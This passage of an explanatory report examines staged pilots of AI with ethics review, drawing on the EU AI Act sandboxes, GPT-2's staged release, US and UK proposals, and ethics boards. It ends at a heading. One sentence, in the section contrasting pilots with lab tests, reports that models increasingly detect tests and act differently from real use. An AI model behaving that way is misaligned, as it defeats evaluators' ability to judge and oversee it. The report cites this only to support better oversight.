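# Staged pilots of advanced AI with ethics review: do they shape later regulation and public trust?

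## What is a staged pilot with ethics review, and what is it supposed to achieve?

A staged pilot puts a technology into real use with limits on its users, place, tasks or duration, and the people in charge relax those limits in steps if the pilot meets set conditions. Governments in the United States and Britain have tested social programmes this way for decades. Some researchers, companies and governments now want to do the same with general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *The Last Vote* (2025), for example, calls on municipal bodies to test political chatbots and content-moderation models in controlled pilots before wider rules arrive. Such proposals usually include ethics review, in which people who do not run the pilot examine the plan, and public engagement, which gives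 outsiders an organised way to learn about the pilot and influence it. Supporters hope that the results will improve later regulation and that the process will earn public trust.

### The parts of a staged pilot

Suppose a city wants to give its housing office an AI assistant to answer tenants' questions, summarise case files and draft letters. A staged pilot takes longer than switching the assistant on everywhere at once, and has seven parts.

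A staged pilot begins with *admission*, when someone with authority decides whether this system, in this office, merits a pilot. *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, published by the OECD, recommends giving priority to projects that combine high innovation potential with substantial risks and a chance to learn about the rules. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, expects less benefit where risks are low or the rules are well established. In the housing office, the open question might be whether tenants who write poor English get worse advice.

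Next comes *ethics review*, in which reviewers look at the plan's risks, its fairness and its treatment of the people affected. A consent form covers only part of this. Jowell (2003), in *Trying It Out*, a review of British government pilots, named two problems that consent doesn't resolve: some people receive a benefit while others go without, and some participants may end up worse off. For example, a tenant who signed a consent form could still lose their home because the assistant misread a deadline. Jowell wanted designers to reduce such problems rather than give up on experiments.

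Tenants, housing officers and advice groups take part through *public engagement*. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI in real conditions, lists some practical benefits: outsiders can identify likely harms before deployment, uses nobody planned and gradual declines in performance. Engagement can be a consultation, or tenants can work with the designers from the start. If it begins only after the city has settled the plan, participants can influence little.

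Then the *limited use* starts. Two of the office's six teams might use the assistant for six months, only for letters, with a housing officer signing each one. Limiting the tasks takes particular care with broadly capable AI, because a model that drafts letters can also give legal advice. The city has to impose the limit through access controls, instructions and supervision.

The pilot also includes *measurement*. Jowell separates impact pilots, which test whether a measure has the intended effect, from process pilots, which test how best to deliver it. An impact pilot needs a comparison, such as the four teams without the assistant. A process pilot might test how much training officers need. The city has to choose its purpose in advance because a design that suits one may be useless for the other. For example, finding that officers are satisfied with the assistant doesn't show whether it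 affects wrongful evictions.

A *gate* is the decision point between stages at which someone with authority widens, holds, changes or stops the pilot. Without a gate, a pilot is only a slow rollout. If the city has already promised the assistant to every tenant by spring, stopping is no longer a real option, and Jowell advised against running a pilot at all in such a case. He also wanted the ministers and officials closest to a policy to keep their distance from decisions about methods and publication, and he considered a pilot successful if it exposed a bad policy.

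The last part is the *report to a rule-maker*, who may work in a regulator, a ministry or a legislature. Regulatory learning is what the rule-maker finds out and can use in guidance, enforcement or law. Article 57 of the EU AI Act provides one channel for such reports. The European Commission and the board of national representatives that advises it may read the "exit reports" from supervised AI trials and must take them into account "as appropriate", but they need not change anything in response. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) finds that the Act's provisions for regulatory learning also lack a clearly defined technical basis for passing information between AI developers and EU rule-makers at scale.

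Nobody has yet run all seven parts together on a broadly capable AI system, so the evidence comes mostly from AI programmes with some of the parts and from older cases such as drones, self-driving cars and genetically modified crops.

### How it differs from its neighbours

Developers already test AI systems in the laboratory before release. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) explain why this leaves gaps by dividing evaluation into three layers: what the system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects wider institutions. A laboratory test can establish how often a model produces false statements. But whether people believe them depends on the reader and the setting, and the effect on shared public knowledge depends on things like the presence of fact-checkers. A pilot mainly adds evidence about what happens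 when people use the system. Laboratory tests have also become less dependable, according to Bengio and colleagues, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. They are still necessary, because faults that a test can catch should be found before tenants encounter them.

A staged commercial release can look just like a pilot from outside, because the developer gradually gives more users access to a model or releases stronger versions of it. But the developer decides when to expand access, may do so for commercial reasons, and does not have to tell policymakers what happened.

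A staged pilot most closely resembles a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator supervises the testing of a product. Sandboxes often waive some rules for the duration, though Interoperable Europe (2025), a European Union programme for digital public services, notes that a waiver is not essential. Real users are not essential either, since the definition in Chapter VI of the EU AI Act covers development, training, validation and testing, with real-world conditions only "where appropriate". Much of the work concerns a single firm's compliance. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, describes officials helping businesses with new legal questions so that their systems comply before they reach the market. A sandbox can include a staged pilot, but many sandbox projects do not.

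The European Union uses the term *living lab* for trials in which citizens help develop an innovation in real settings. The European Commission's *Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023) distinguishes living labs from sandboxes, and living labs typically do not involve a regulator. A staged pilot with ethics review and public engagement tries to combine the citizen participation of a living lab with the contact with the regulator that a sandbox provides.

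Jowell reserves the word "pilot" for a rigorous early evaluation of a *policy* while officials can still adjust it. An AI pilot instead tests a technology, so someone still has to work out what rule should follow from the results. If the housing assistant gets one deadline in fifty wrong, a ministry could ban it, license it or require a human check, and the error rate alone does not determine which option is right.

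### The Collingridge dilemma

The case for staged pilots with ethics review rests on a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in 1980. Early in a technology's development, society can still change its course, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling review his reasons for this later difficulty in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Technologies become entrenched. Firms and countries compete to perfect one design and stop exploring others, experts defend the commitments they have made, and large systems with long lead times are expensive to correct.

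Collingridge recommended decisions that do little harm if they prove wrong. He advised keeping several options open, moving in increments, keeping fixed costs low when the cost of correction is unknown, and continuing to look for errors after a technology has settled in. A staged pilot follows that advice closely. The city learns from real tenants, and only two teams would have to return to the old procedure if the pilot failed. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge wanted affected people to share in decisions but did not explain how to identify them in advance or give them real influence, and pilots leave the same questions open.

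Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly, so waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They also warn that a government that acts too early may entrench a measure that does not work, so that the rule, like the technology, becomes hard to change.

Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the dilemma real but often manageable. Regulators did well where a new technology caused harm in familiar ways, such as through known pollutants, and where they could build caution into a few well-run facilities, as in civil aviation. They struggled where harm depended on how people chose to use a technology, and where one name covered a loose collection of capabilities. Parson puts artificial intelligence in that last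 group. He advises accepting controls under uncertainty, provided that regulators can later tighten, loosen or redirect them, which is close to what a gate does.

A pilot avoids the dilemma only if some scale of use is large enough to reveal the effects and small enough to reverse. Such a scale surely exists for errors in letters, but it may not for effects that appear only when most landlords and tenants rely on such assistants. Reversal is also harder than it looks. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on general-purpose AI in policing, warns that sunk costs, staff dependence and public promises about productivity make it difficult to withdraw a system once it is part of daily work. It recommends pausing operational use until there are evaluation methods and findings specific to policing. This is a serious objection to any pilot that amounts to early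 deployment with an evaluation attached. It has less force against a short trial with a fixed end and a working fallback, and some findings about behaviour in real police work may be hard to obtain without such a trial.

### Three claims

People who recommend staged pilots tend to claim that pilots produce knowledge, that the knowledge changes rules, and that the process earns trust. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be true while the others are false.

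A pilot can produce sound knowledge without changing regulation. The OECD reports that turning sandbox results into better regulation remains difficult even in Korea, which has long experience of regulatory experiments. Governments can also change rules without that knowledge, as when they extend a programme nationally before the evaluation is finished. And a trial too short or too small to measure much may still please residents who felt listened to.

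The claims can even conflict. An honest report that the housing assistant misled tenants is useful to a regulator but may well lower trust in the assistant, while raising trust in the city that published it. The European Commission warned in its 2023 guidance that a lack of public scrutiny may undermine the legitimacy of innovation policy and consumers' acceptance of new products. That is a reason to expect engagement to help, but not a measurement of its effect.

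### Did the pilot change the rule?

The second claim needs a way to be measured, because "the pilot informed policy" is vague. Four steps are enough to compare cases. "Rule" here covers law, guidance and enforcement practice, though a new paragraph of guidance is a smaller achievement than a new statute.

| Step | What happens | In the housing example |
|---|---|---|
| Findings ignored | The results leave no trace in the rule or its supporting documents | The ministry issues guidance on AI in housing and never mentions the pilot |
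| Findings cited | Officials refer to the results, but the rule would read the same without them | The foreword to the guidance praises the pilot |
| Content changed | At least one provision differs because of the results | The guidance requires an officer to check every deadline, because the pilot found errors there |
| Existence or timing changed | Officials adopt, drop, hasten or delay a whole rule because of the results | The ministry abandons a planned ban, or brings a law forward |

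The steps measure influence, not merit. A rule-maker may be right to ignore a weak pilot. A decision not to regulate also belongs on the last step if the pilot's findings led to it.

Placing a case on the scale is hard because a rule that follows a pilot may not have resulted from it. One political commitment can produce both, or an accident, an election or a neighbour's example can produce the rule alone. For example, Scotland piloted court orders that put drug-using offenders into treatment and regular testing, and began a phased national rollout in September 2001 after encouraging interim findings. According to Jowell's review, pressure in the Scottish Parliament and the earlier rollout of the same orders in England and Wales influenced the decision to move early.

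People can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a pilot's influence because they track only the scheme it tested. Britain piloted Earnings Top-Up, a benefit for people in low-paid work, for several years. Voters then elected a new government, which preferred a tax credit and a minimum wage. The benefit never went national, for reasons that had little to do with the findings, but Jowell credits the pilot with improving the design of later policies.

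Four kinds of evidence help to tell these situations apart. The first is *dates*, because findings can shape a rule only if they reach the rule-maker before the text is final. PIRU, a British policy research unit, notes that in many so-called pilots, officials decided before the evaluators reported. Dates are better for ruling out influence than for proving it, but a late final report doesn't settle the question, because officials who supervise a trial learn from it long before the report is published.

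The rule's own record, which includes impact assessments, replies to consultations and successive drafts, is more informative. If officials changed a draft after receiving a particular finding and explained the change in a note, that is strong evidence that the finding influenced the rule. A citation alone proves little, because officials have good reason to cite evidence that supports a decision they have already made.

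*Matching content* means that a provision corresponds to something the pilot found. More specific matches are stronger evidence that the pilot influenced the rule. Almost any rule on AI will call for human oversight, so that requirement is no evidence of a pilot's influence, but a duty to check deadlines in eviction letters would be hard to explain without the pilot. Jowell describes a trial of information packs for home sellers, covering 159 houses and flats, which found that the report on a property's condition needed changes. If the later national scheme included those same changes, that would be a specific match.

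The remaining test is a *comparison case*, a similar place that ran no pilot. If that place adopted the same rule at the same time, the pilot probably made little difference. Such comparisons rarely isolate the pilot's effect, because governments that run pilots may also be the most interested in regulating.

If the only evidence is that a pilot came before a regulation and an official document mentions its findings, the defensible verdict is "findings cited". Outsiders sometimes cannot establish even that. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, an exit report may be made public only if the company and the national authority both agree, so the lack of a public record may mean that the findings had no influence or only that nobody published them.

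## Who has proposed or started such pilots for broadly capable AI?

AI companies have the most experience releasing broadly capable systems in steps, and they make the release decisions themselves. Some researchers want a regulator to decide instead. The European Union has written supervised testing into law, while American and British politicians have proposed trials in which companies could set aside certain rules.

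### Releases run by developers

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the values that a model adjusts during training), because it worried that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the nine months that followed. OpenAI released the version with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In May it also released sample texts from all four versions, so that researchers could build detectors for generated text and look for bias before they had the larger models.

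Four academic partners studied GPT-2 during the delay. Cornell University tested how easily disinformation written by the model deceives people, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after the model had been trained further on a specialised subject.

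OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Its staff found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people discussing it seemed to have little technical skill. State-backed groups are much harder to observe, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, so the monitoring gave fair evidence about amateurs but only weak evidence about the groups best able to do harm.

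OpenAI relied on its own judgement in deciding to continue. Solaiman and colleagues cite the lack of visible misuse, the useful applications that people had built and the partners' research, but they name no level of misuse that would have stopped the release. A company also has much less control over access once others can build the same model. A group at Brown University had published one similar to OpenAI's, partly to show that it was possible, and Solaiman and colleagues concede that motivated people could reproduce the results even if OpenAI withheld its own version.

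GPT-2's staged release also differed from the housing pilot in that it limited the model's size. Anyone could download each published version and use it for anything. People could keep their copies, so OpenAI could pause before releasing the next version but could not withdraw the last one. OpenAI consulted activists, researchers and companies that disinformation campaigns might target, and its staff spoke to members of Congress, but no regulator had to receive or answer the findings.

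OpenAI later made gradual release a general policy, which it calls *iterative deployment*. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that releasing successively stronger systems gives people and institutions time to adapt and governments time to write rules, while the company learns from real use. By then OpenAI kept its main models on its own computers and sold access to them, so it could reverse a release more easily than with GPT-2 by changing the model or cutting off a customer. Under the approach Altman described, policymakers gain time and experience but have no formal part in the decision to proceed.

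A developer can also divide access by type of user. For example, a company might offer everyone a version of its model with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and let organisations that work in those fields apply for a less restricted one. By requiring applications, the company limits use of the riskier version and knows something about who has it. But this counts as staging only if the company learns from one group before it admits the next. If it releases both versions on the same day, it can't use experience with one to decide whether to release the other.

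### Proposals from researchers

Researchers have proposed both gathering better evidence before wide release and giving a regulator the power to refuse release. The municipal pilots in *The Last Vote* are a proposal of the first kind. Weidinger and colleagues' work on evaluation gives a reason to run such pilots. If a system serves some groups of users worse than others, that difference may foreshadow unequal effects across society, and a pilot with a few hundred tenants could reveal it while it is still small. They also point out that someone has to judge any result against a standard such as "safe enough", and that choosing the standard is partly a decision about values. Ethics reviewers would be a natural choice to make that decision.

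Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes requiring government authorisation for the most powerful models, which regulators would identify by the amount of computing used in training. The usual threshold when he wrote was 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Governments prefer such a threshold to a direct test of ability because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Companies would at first notify the government of large training runs and share the results of their own safety tests. Independent bodies, such as government AI safety institutes, would then take over more of the testing.

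In Belfield's final phase, which he calls "release gate regulation", a regulator decides whether the company may deploy the model. If the tests do not show that the model and its safeguards are acceptably safe, the regulator can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Governments could enforce the system by denying uncooperative companies access to large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield admits that his case weakens if developers find ways to make powerful models with much less concentrated computing.

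Belfield's proposal supplies the independent decision that the companies' releases lack, but that decision comes before deployment and relies mainly on tests. A regulator could combine this approach with a staged pilot by authorising release to a limited group and using the results to decide on the next group, though Belfield does not develop this idea. His scheme concentrates on national security and system safety, and it gives no particular role to the people the model would affect.

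### The EU's sandboxes

The EU AI Act offers companies two ways to test a system under official supervision before putting it on the market: regulatory sandboxes (Articles 57 to 59) and testing in real-world conditions outside them (Articles 60 and 61). A company cannot avoid these rules by calling its product a beta version. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the Act exempts much research before market release but not real-world testing, and that even supplying a product for free can count as putting it on the market.

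To enter a sandbox, a company agrees a plan with a national authority. The authority advises the company on the law and helps it identify risks, including those to fundamental rights. The authority can suspend the tests temporarily or permanently if the company cannot reduce serious risks. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, participants remain liable for damage to third parties, but they do not face administrative fines under the Act if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith.

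Participation is voluntary, and Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that companies will find it attractive. The authority cannot relax the Act's requirements during the trial, and participants may worry about confidentiality. A company that completes the sandbox gains no legal presumption that its system complies, though it receives an exit report that can speed up the later compliance check. Ahern also fears that companies will seek out the most accommodating national sandbox.

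The Act therefore requires the European Commission to set common rules on admission, monitoring and exit, and the Commission published a draft in December 2025. According to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*, small firms would join free of charge, while larger ones might have to cover the authority's costs. Only systems not yet on the market or being significantly modified would qualify, so a company could bring in a heavily revised chatbot, but not an existing one simply to study its effects.

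Article 59 lets companies reuse personal data from other sources to develop certain systems in the public interest, on strict conditions. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) singles out one condition as particularly challenging: the processing may not lead to measures or decisions that affect the people concerned. This restriction matters for any pilot in public services. A city could, for example, use old tenancy files to see how the housing assistant would have handled them, but it could not let that processing decide those tenants' cases. The rule protects people, but it also makes this part of a sandbox more like a simulation than a pilot.

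### Testing in real-world conditions

Articles 60 and 61 come closer to a pilot, because they let a company test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox. The company submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act's rules on products. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved unless national law does not allow silent approval. The test may last six months, and the company can extend it by another six. The Act originally limited such testing to uses on its high-risk list, such as recruitment and education. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended it to AI in many regulated products and allowed member states to create similar schemes for other regulated products.

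The protections focus on individual participants. Article 61 requires their informed consent and lets them refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The company must also tell them how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. For example, a job applicant who agreed to take part in an employer's test of a tool that ranks applicants could leave the test and ask the employer to ignore the ranking. Article 60 leaves in place any ethics review that other laws require but does not add one.

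Neither route requires a company to widen use in stages. A sandbox plan could include stages, and an authority could insist on them, but the Act would also allow a single test of fixed size followed by the ordinary route to market. Public engagement is also optional. Authorities "may allow" other organisations to take part in a sandbox, and consent under Article 61 lets participants control their own involvement but gives the public no influence over the plan.

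### How EU results should reach the rules

One stated aim of the sandboxes is to contribute to "evidence-based regulatory learning". Each national authority must report annually to the board of national representatives and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI. The reports cover incidents, lessons and, where relevant, recommended changes to the Act. The authorities must publish them at least in abridged form, so the public will learn something even where a company keeps its exit report confidential. The Commission must take the annual reports into account "where appropriate".

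*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this evidence would reach the Commission. Companies would generate it; national authorities, the AI Office and the board would collect and condense it; and the Commission would act on it. The Commission can change detailed rules itself, but changing the Act also requires the Parliament and the Council. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a difficulty at the start of this process. An engineer asked to assess robustness looks for a benchmark and a numerical threshold, while a lawyer thinks of a legal obligation, and neither can easily tell whether the other's answer is adequate. An annual report could therefore contain many test results but little that a rule-maker can use.

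The timetable makes it unlikely that sandboxes will influence the rules early on. The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, moved it to 2 August 2027. They also postponed the main duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day, its first annual report will be due in August 2028, eight months after the duties for listed uses begin. Its findings could still improve guidance and later revisions, but companies would already be following the first version of the rules.

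*AI regulatory sandboxes: State of play and implementation challenges* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service, cites a count by Ahern from August 2025. Only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were setting one up, and sixteen had not announced their plans. Spain's sandbox had taken in 12 high-risk systems.

### Proposals in the United States and Britain

Unlike the EU Act, the American and British plans would let authorities relax rules during a trial. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal rule for two years, with renewals up to a total of ten years. The company would have to explain how it would control the risks. The office would consult the agencies responsible for the rule and report to Congress each year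 on the waivers, so that Congress could consider permanent changes. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and companies can apply for waivers only if Congress passes it.

A separate bill would create AI testing programmes inside financial regulators. FedScoop's *SEC chair considers 'innovation exemption' for in-house AI testing* reported in February 2026 that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, supported the bill's premise. He was also considering his own time-limited exemption, conditional on investor protection. The exemption would be limited in scope, like a pilot, but it would cover financial firms rather than broadly capable AI in general.

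Britain's technology department proposed a cross-economy sandbox, the AI Growth Lab, in October 2025 and invited evidence on it until January 2026. Companies would test AI products under supervision while the authorities temporarily changed specific rules that hindered them. The department asked whether central government or individual regulators should run the lab, so it had not yet decided who would admit participants. Narrower government programmes already exist, including one in Utah and one at the MHRA, the British medicines regulator.

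### What each scheme leaves out

| Scheme | Who admits participants? | Who reviews ethics? | Does the public have a say? | What leads to wider use? | Who must read the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 staged release | OpenAI chose research partners; anyone could download released versions | OpenAI, with research by partners | Talks with selected outsiders | OpenAI's judgement | No rule-maker |
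| Iterative deployment and restricted access | The company | The company | Mainly as users | The company's judgement | No rule-maker, as a condition of release |
| Belfield's release gate | A regulator, for the most powerful models | No separate review; independent bodies test safety | No particular role | The regulator's authorisation | The regulator |
| EU sandboxes | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | The supervising authority checks risks to rights | Optional | End of the plan, then the ordinary route to market | AI Office and board; Commission "where appropriate" |
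| EU real-world testing | The company recruits people after the authority approves the plan | Reviewers, where other law requires it | Individual consent and withdrawal | End of the test, then the ordinary route to market | The market surveillance authority |
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | White House science office, with agencies | Agencies consider risks | No organised dialogue | Renewal of the waiver or a permanent rule change | Congress receives a yearly report |
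| AI Growth Lab (proposal) | Central government or regulators | Not settled in the consultation | Consultation on the plan itself | Not settled in the consultation | Not settled in the consultation |

Independent ethics review and public engagement are the parts these pilots most often lack. In an EU sandbox, the closest equivalent to an independent reviewer is the data protection authority, which must take part when a system processes personal data. But it reviews how data is used, and a housing assistant can give bad advice without breaking a data protection rule. None of the schemes requires organisers to show their plan to a panel of affected people before the trial starts, or to answer the panel's objections.

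Gates are more common, but most control entry to a trial or to the market. Only the developers have repeatedly widened access to broadly capable models in steps, and no rule-maker had to approve each step. Belfield would give a regulator that power but base the decision on tests. An authority could combine staged access with a regulator's control over each step by approving an EU sandbox plan with stages and published conditions for moving between them. The Act already permits this, so the bigger obstacle is that authorities have no duty to do it.

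The schemes also differ in whether they examine a general-purpose model or one application of it. The developers' releases and Belfield's gate concern the model itself. An EU sandbox admits AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot or a tool for ranking job applicants. These systems need not be high-risk, so a general-purpose assistant can enter. The 2026 amendments also allow the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. The amendments exclude several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

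This is the closest EU law comes to a pilot scheme for broadly capable AI, but the AI Office may decide not to create it. If the office does create it, small and medium-sized firms will have priority, although the companies that build both a leading model and the product on top of it are mostly large. The housing assistant would probably not qualify. If the city's supplier had built the assistant on another company's model, the supplier would apply to a national sandbox, where the authority would be supervising a firm that may know little about how the developer trained the model.

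A system that qualifies still needs a specific plan for what the participants will test. A more precise list of permitted tasks makes the trial easier to supervise, but the trial then reveals less about how people would use the assistant without those limits.

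## What do ethics review and public engagement add to a pilot?

When a company releases a new technology, it learns some of the effects only after people start using it. Some philosophers therefore describe such a release as an experiment on society, even if nobody planned it as one. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) examines when such an experiment is acceptable. It defines a technology as experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Unlike a bridge of a familiar design, an AI agent (software that plans and carries out tasks on someone's behalf) would currently meet this definition.

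Medical researchers ask each subject for informed consent, but van de Poel doubts that this works for technology. Organisers often cannot identify everyone a technology will affect. Some risks, such as an explosion at a chemical plant, fall on a whole neighbourhood, so requiring each person's consent would let one resident veto a project however much good it did. People also cannot give informed consent to risks that are still unknown.

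### Sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment

Van de Poel derives sixteen conditions for experimental technology from five principles. Four come from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. He checked these against three codes for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American "Common Rule") and found that the principles covered almost every obligation in the codes. He added the fifth, responsibility, to settle who must act.

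Suppose the city from the earlier example now plans to offer 3,000 tenants an AI agent that writes to landlords, books repairs and agrees payment plans for them. The last column shows one way to meet the conditions.

| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions | The tenants' agent |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way exists to learn about the risks and benefits. 2. Organisers monitor data and risks while protecting privacy. 3. They are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment. 4. They contain risks as far as reasonably possible. 5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more. 6. They keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in. 7. They avoid undermining resilience. | The city tests the agent on invented cases, then starts with 200 tenants. It caps the sums the agent can commit and keeps enough housing officers to take over. |
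| Doing good | 8. Organisers can reasonably expect social benefits. | The city has grounds to expect quicker repairs. |
| Responsibility | 9. Everyone knows who sets up, runs, monitors, evaluates, adapts and stops the experiment. | A named official can switch the agent off, and the contract says who investigates errors. |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Subjects receive information. 11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment. 12. Subjects can influence it, from set-up to stopping. 13. They can withdraw. | The elected council votes on the plan, tenants help to review results, and anyone can return to a human officer. |
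| Acting justly | 14. Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit particularly. 15. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. 16. Organisers reverse harm or, if they cannot, compensate for it. | An officer checks every case that involves eviction, and the city compensates tenants for the agent's mistakes. |

The agent also affects people who never signed up for it. A landlord who receives forty machine-written complaints a week is part of the experiment and has no way to withdraw. Van de Poel addresses this with collective consent through an elected body (condition 11). He recognises that a majority might then impose unacceptable sacrifices on a few people, and relies on the remaining conditions for autonomy and justice to prevent that.

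People can also find it difficult to withdraw even when they have a formal right to. In *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) apply the sixteen conditions to warehouses and warn that employees may feel obliged to join tracking schemes that are officially voluntary. Housing officers whose manager asks them to supervise the agent would face much the same pressure.

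Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, so someone has to weigh the conditions against one another rather than use them as a checklist. He leaves open how to organise the debate about this.

### What research ethics committees leave out

Universities and hospitals already have research ethics committees, known in the United States as institutional review boards, which examine studies before they start. Committee members consider the risks to participants, how the researchers will recruit them and what information the consent form includes, and they can refuse permission.

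These committees focus on the people taking part in a study. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, point out that under American guidance, they should disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) adds that the law often requires them to exclude dangers to society. Many also decline to review AI research at all, because it studies an algorithm, not a person.

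A committee might well agree to review the tenants' agent, since tenants would be using it, but the review would still miss a lot. Landlords and neighbours would not sign consent forms. The agent could also harm a group without the harm being visible in any one case. If it won better terms for tenants who write fluent English, the gap between tenants would widen even if no one was worse off than before. The EU's consent rules for real-world testing also fail to cover people who don't use the system and harms to groups.

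A company may not need ethics review at all. The American system grew out of a condition on public research funding, so a firm that tests a product on its own customers at its own expense often falls outside it. Some firms review their work anyway. Microsoft's research division has run an ethics programme since 2013 that also considers effects on communities.

### Stanford's review

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover the risks that its ethics committee left out. Researchers must complete the review before they receive funding from the university's AI institute. They write a statement describing the risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and explain which design decisions will reduce them. Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the scheme, added the requirement to explain design decisions after early applicants named risks and then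 argued that they were unlikely.

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, first selects proposals on merit. At least two academics from different fields then read each one and score their concern from one to five, and the ethics panel meets to discuss the hardest cases. The panel can recommend funding at once or ask the researchers to respond. In its first year it reviewed 41 proposals, asked for responses on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. The institute reports that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2024). The most common concern was bias, raised in 80% of projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61%.

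Bernstein and colleagues describe three cases that the review affected to very different degrees. In one, a team planned AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether software rewarded for keeping pupils engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team agreed to design every system for a classroom with a teacher present, test the systems with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity.

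Another team was developing a sensor for stress at work. The panel wanted design features that would make it harder for employers to use the sensor for surveillance. The researchers first replied with measures to protect their data, and the panel later accepted a promise to explain the sensor's privacy features in their publications. In the third case, the panel doubted a team's argument that authoritarian governments would have little use for its remote-sensing models, but it approved the project without requiring a reply.

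In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded thought the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The leaders of 23 of the 35 small projects responded. Bernstein and colleagues caution that they did not measure attitudes beforehand and that a few people had applied because of the review. The survey is fair evidence that researchers found the process useful, but it cannot show whether their projects did less harm.

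The panel could delay funding or advise against it, but the institute made the final decision. The public had no direct influence because all the panellists were academics. Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community representatives an obvious limitation. The panel has since criticised a quarter of the projects it reviewed for excluding affected communities.

### Company ethics boards and Axon

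When a company pays for its own pilot, no outside funder can withhold money, so any internal reviewers need another source of power. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out a company's choices: what the board is responsible for, whether it is a separate legal body, who sits on it, whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. A board could plan a staged release or review each launch, much as a research ethics committee does but with a wider remit. Schuett and colleagues also see a risk that other teams will check less carefully if they expect the board to catch problems.

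Few boards have binding powers. Meta's Oversight Board has them, but over posts on Facebook and Instagram. Google closed its external advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about some members.

Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police, had an advisory board that for a time influenced its products. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed to hold off. In June 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. They disclosed that a majority had recently voted against even a limited police pilot of such drones. Axon paused the project amid the publicity, so the resignations seem to have had more effect than the vote. The company later set up a new council, which, as Schuett and colleagues describe it, gives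 feedback on a limited number of products.

In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon described the trial as early field research, and only a small group of officers wore the cameras. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the former board, objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or expert scrutiny. Axon had followed the board's advice for six years but had always been free to abandon it. Passers-by had even less say, because they could not withdraw from the trial.

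### SPICE, a field test with a gate

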